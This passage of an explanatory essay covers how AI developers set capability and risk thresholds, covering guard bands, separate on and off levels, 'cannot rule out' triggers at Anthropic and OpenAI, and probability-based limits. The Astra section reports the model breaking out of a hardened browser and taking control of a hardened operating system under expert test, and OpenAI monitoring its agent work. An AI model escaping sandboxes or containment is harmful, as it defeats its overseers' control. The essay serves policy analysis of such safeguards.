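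| 45% | 32% | 87% | 36% |
| 50% | 56% | 96% | 95% |

With the guard band on the short test, a developer would put safeguards on two-thirds of models that can do only 40% of the tasks. The longer test avoids almost all of these false alarms.

The width of the guard band should also depend on how bad it is to miss a model above the pass mark, compared with applying the safeguards. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model is above the mark exceeds 5%. With no earlier evidence about the model's ability, that means acting at a score of about 37%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the developer should act at a 1% chance, or a score of about 32%.

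A guard band covers only the errors that the developer included when calculating it. If poor tools lower a model's score by 10 points, they use up most of a 13-point band. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also called for a buffer, sized to a sixfold increase in scale. But in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones.

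### Separate on and off levels

Noise can also cause a decision to be reversed repeatedly. Suppose a developer tests each new version of a model on 40 fresh tasks, and the true success rate stays at 37%. Each version has about an even chance of completing at least 15 tasks, so if the developer followed the latest score, it would turn its safeguards on or off after about half of the tests.

A thermostat avoids this problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The developer could similarly turn safeguards on at 15 tasks and off only at 10 or fewer. Once they were on, the chance of turning them off after any one test would fall to about 8%.

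This makes false alarms last longer. If a model with a true rate of 30% set off the safeguards by chance, it would take about three more tests, on average, before the developer could turn them off. The developer could shorten the wait by using a larger test for this decision. On 400 tasks, a model with a true rate of 30% would score below 35% about 98% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 50% would almost never do so.

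Set-up costs are another reason for a gap between the two levels. Suppose that building the safeguards costs $40 million of the $50 million, and running them for a year costs the other $10 million. Before the developer builds them, the cutoff is 1%. Once they are built, keeping them for another year costs only $10 million, so the developer should turn them off only if the probability falls below 0.2%.

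Separate levels for starting and ending a duty are most useful for quantities that can fall as well as rise, such as the pace of AI progress. A company could take on extra duties when it estimates that the pace has reached double the old rate, and drop them only after its estimate has stayed below 1.5 times the old rate for six months.

### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies have already acted on the possibility that a model was dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" those thresholds, a guard band whose width the policy did not state.

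Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

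The protections, which Anthropic had prepared in advance, included AI classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The company expected the classifiers to block some legitimate work, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Karnofsky reported that the evidence was still inconclusive nine months later.

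OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. One defender of the decision, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on biological and nuclear threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. But the system performed much like older models such as o3, as ailabwatch pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent*, so the classification had changed more than the measured abilities.

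OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'", without mentioning that uncertainty (Fortune, 2026). By July, OpenAI was treating even the cheapest model in its new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

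On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

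Further tests settled the question within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that one, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed the model was Critical. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, though it had also paused some training for two weeks because of a separate security incident.

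OpenAI released the model on September 3, the date of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computers, and at first offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both November models from OpenAI were also Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

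The doubt about biological weapons lasted at least nine months at Anthropic, compared with 25 days for the doubt about hacking. One likely reason is that a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works, but cannot let a novice build a biological weapon. A precautionary trigger for biology may therefore stay on for a long time without anyone learning whether it was needed.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, since nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. Companies must therefore be using some unstated probability. They could state it, for example by promising to add safeguards unless the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 5%. Otherwise, a company that wants to avoid adding safeguards can say that it has ruled the danger out.

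A commitment triggered by a probability is easier to honour when the required response takes little work. When Anthropic struggled in February 2026 to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A report takes little enough work to be justified even when the probability of a crossing is very low. The same doubt would be a much weaker reason for a pause that might last years.

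### Limits on risk itself

A developer could also set a limit on the risk itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model would not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.

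They recommend using such limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out which abilities would push the risk above the limit. This would make thresholds for different dangers more consistent. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately might accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Considering likelihood can also loosen a threshold, because a model that could help an attacker may still pose little risk if few attackers can get access to it or society has good defences.

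Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. The paper gives these examples.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
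| Accident killing 1,000 people, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |
| Failure that stops a US aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | No separate limit given |

The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones for the same number of deaths, so AI regulators have no agreed figure to copy. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. The shipping industry did more of its own analysis. It used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits if much of AI's value comes from scientific advances.

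Between the two limits, operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the kind of gradual duty that experts supported in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. They must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a regulator draws that line at three times the benefit, and a measure would halve the chance of a $5 billion disaster. If that chance is 1%, the benefit is $25 million, so the operator must pay up to $75 million. At 0.1% it must pay up to $7.5 million, and at 0.01% up to $750,000. Because the duty shrinks as the risk falls, crossing the lower limit changes little. The upper limit is still a cliff, because any activity above it must stop. Critics say ALARP is vague and can lead to harmful caution.

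Regulators also have to define which risks count together. US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. An AI company that divided its hacking risk into ten categories could meet a limit in each one while its total risk was almost ten times that limit.

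The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. But its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them "currently challenging to implement" and describes capability thresholds as an effective compromise. Airlines have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little comparable data. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues took a similar view. On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22 on the scale from −2 to 2) but were exactly neutral on whether crossing one should automatically block a release.

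### Are the estimates good enough?

The main objection to triggering anything by a probability is that the estimates are weak, but how much this matters depends on the cutoff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast of an AI catastrophe was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Both groups would support a measure worth taking at a probability of 1% or more, and neither would support one worth taking only at 20% or more, but they would disagree about a measure with a cutoff of 5%.

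A developer should not wait just because the probability is uncertain. Suppose an analyst can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 10%, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The median is 1%, but the average is 2.1%, because values above 1% can be much further from it than values below. If the cutoff is 1%, the developer should act, since the average exceeds it.

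The developer should also pay for better evidence. If the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%, the average is 1.6%, and the developer should spend $50 million on safeguards. A test that revealed the true probability would let it skip the safeguards half the time. Its average cost would then fall to $30 million, including losses from the disasters that still happened, so the test would be worth up to $20 million.

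Capability thresholds also depend on weak estimates of risk. A company that acts when a model can do half of a set of hacking tasks has implicitly judged that the risk is acceptable when the model can do 40% of them. But test scores are easier to measure and check than probabilities, which is a good reason to use them for day-to-day decisions.

### Who makes the estimate?

A developer that estimates its own risk has a reason to estimate low. If a risk above 1% triggers safeguards costing $50 million, changing the estimate from 1.1% to 0.9% saves the whole $50 million. Outsiders may never discover the error. If the true probability is 2% a year and the company reports 0.1%, there is still a 98% chance that nothing will go wrong in a given year.

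The surveyed experts considered it a serious problem that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (average agreement 1.44), and were slightly less worried about the lack of reliable methods (1.23). But a company that sets no limit in advance can decide that any estimate is acceptable after seeing it. A fixed limit prevents this, but gives the company a stronger motive to bias the estimate.

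Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. They would also let different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps someone to choose a weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily aim for a particular combined figure. But the probabilities are multiplied together, so a bias that all the assessors share would compound. If each of the five gave a probability 20% too low, the combined figure would be 67% too low.

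A company could further limit its own influence by naming the assessors before training starts and publishing how it will combine their answers. Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress has neither safeguard, even though it can be met based on what the company "expects".

### Does a probability limit create a new cliff?

A 1% limit creates a cliff for the developer, which has to pay $50 million for safeguards if the estimate is 1.01% and nothing if it is 0.99%. Society faces almost no cliff if the limit is set where the average loss equals the cost of the safeguards, because using them and skipping them are about equally good at that point. A limit in the wrong place is more harmful. If a regulator set it at 5% with the same costs, a developer at 4.9% could skip the safeguards, and society would face an average loss of $245 million to save $50 million.

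A regulator can reduce the cliff a developer faces by choosing a milder consequence. A developer that crosses a limit could have to tell the board or the regulator, or run another round of tests with outside evaluators. The surveyed experts strongly favoured further scrutiny when a limit is crossed, with an average of 1.49.

Insurance could remove the cliff. Suppose a developer without safeguards had to buy full cover at a price equal to the average loss. At a probability of 0.9% it would pay $45 million for insurance, and at 1.1% it would add the safeguards for $50 million. Its costs would no longer jump, and it would switch at 1% without being told to. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster also has a reason not to underestimate the risk, at least for losses it could pay.
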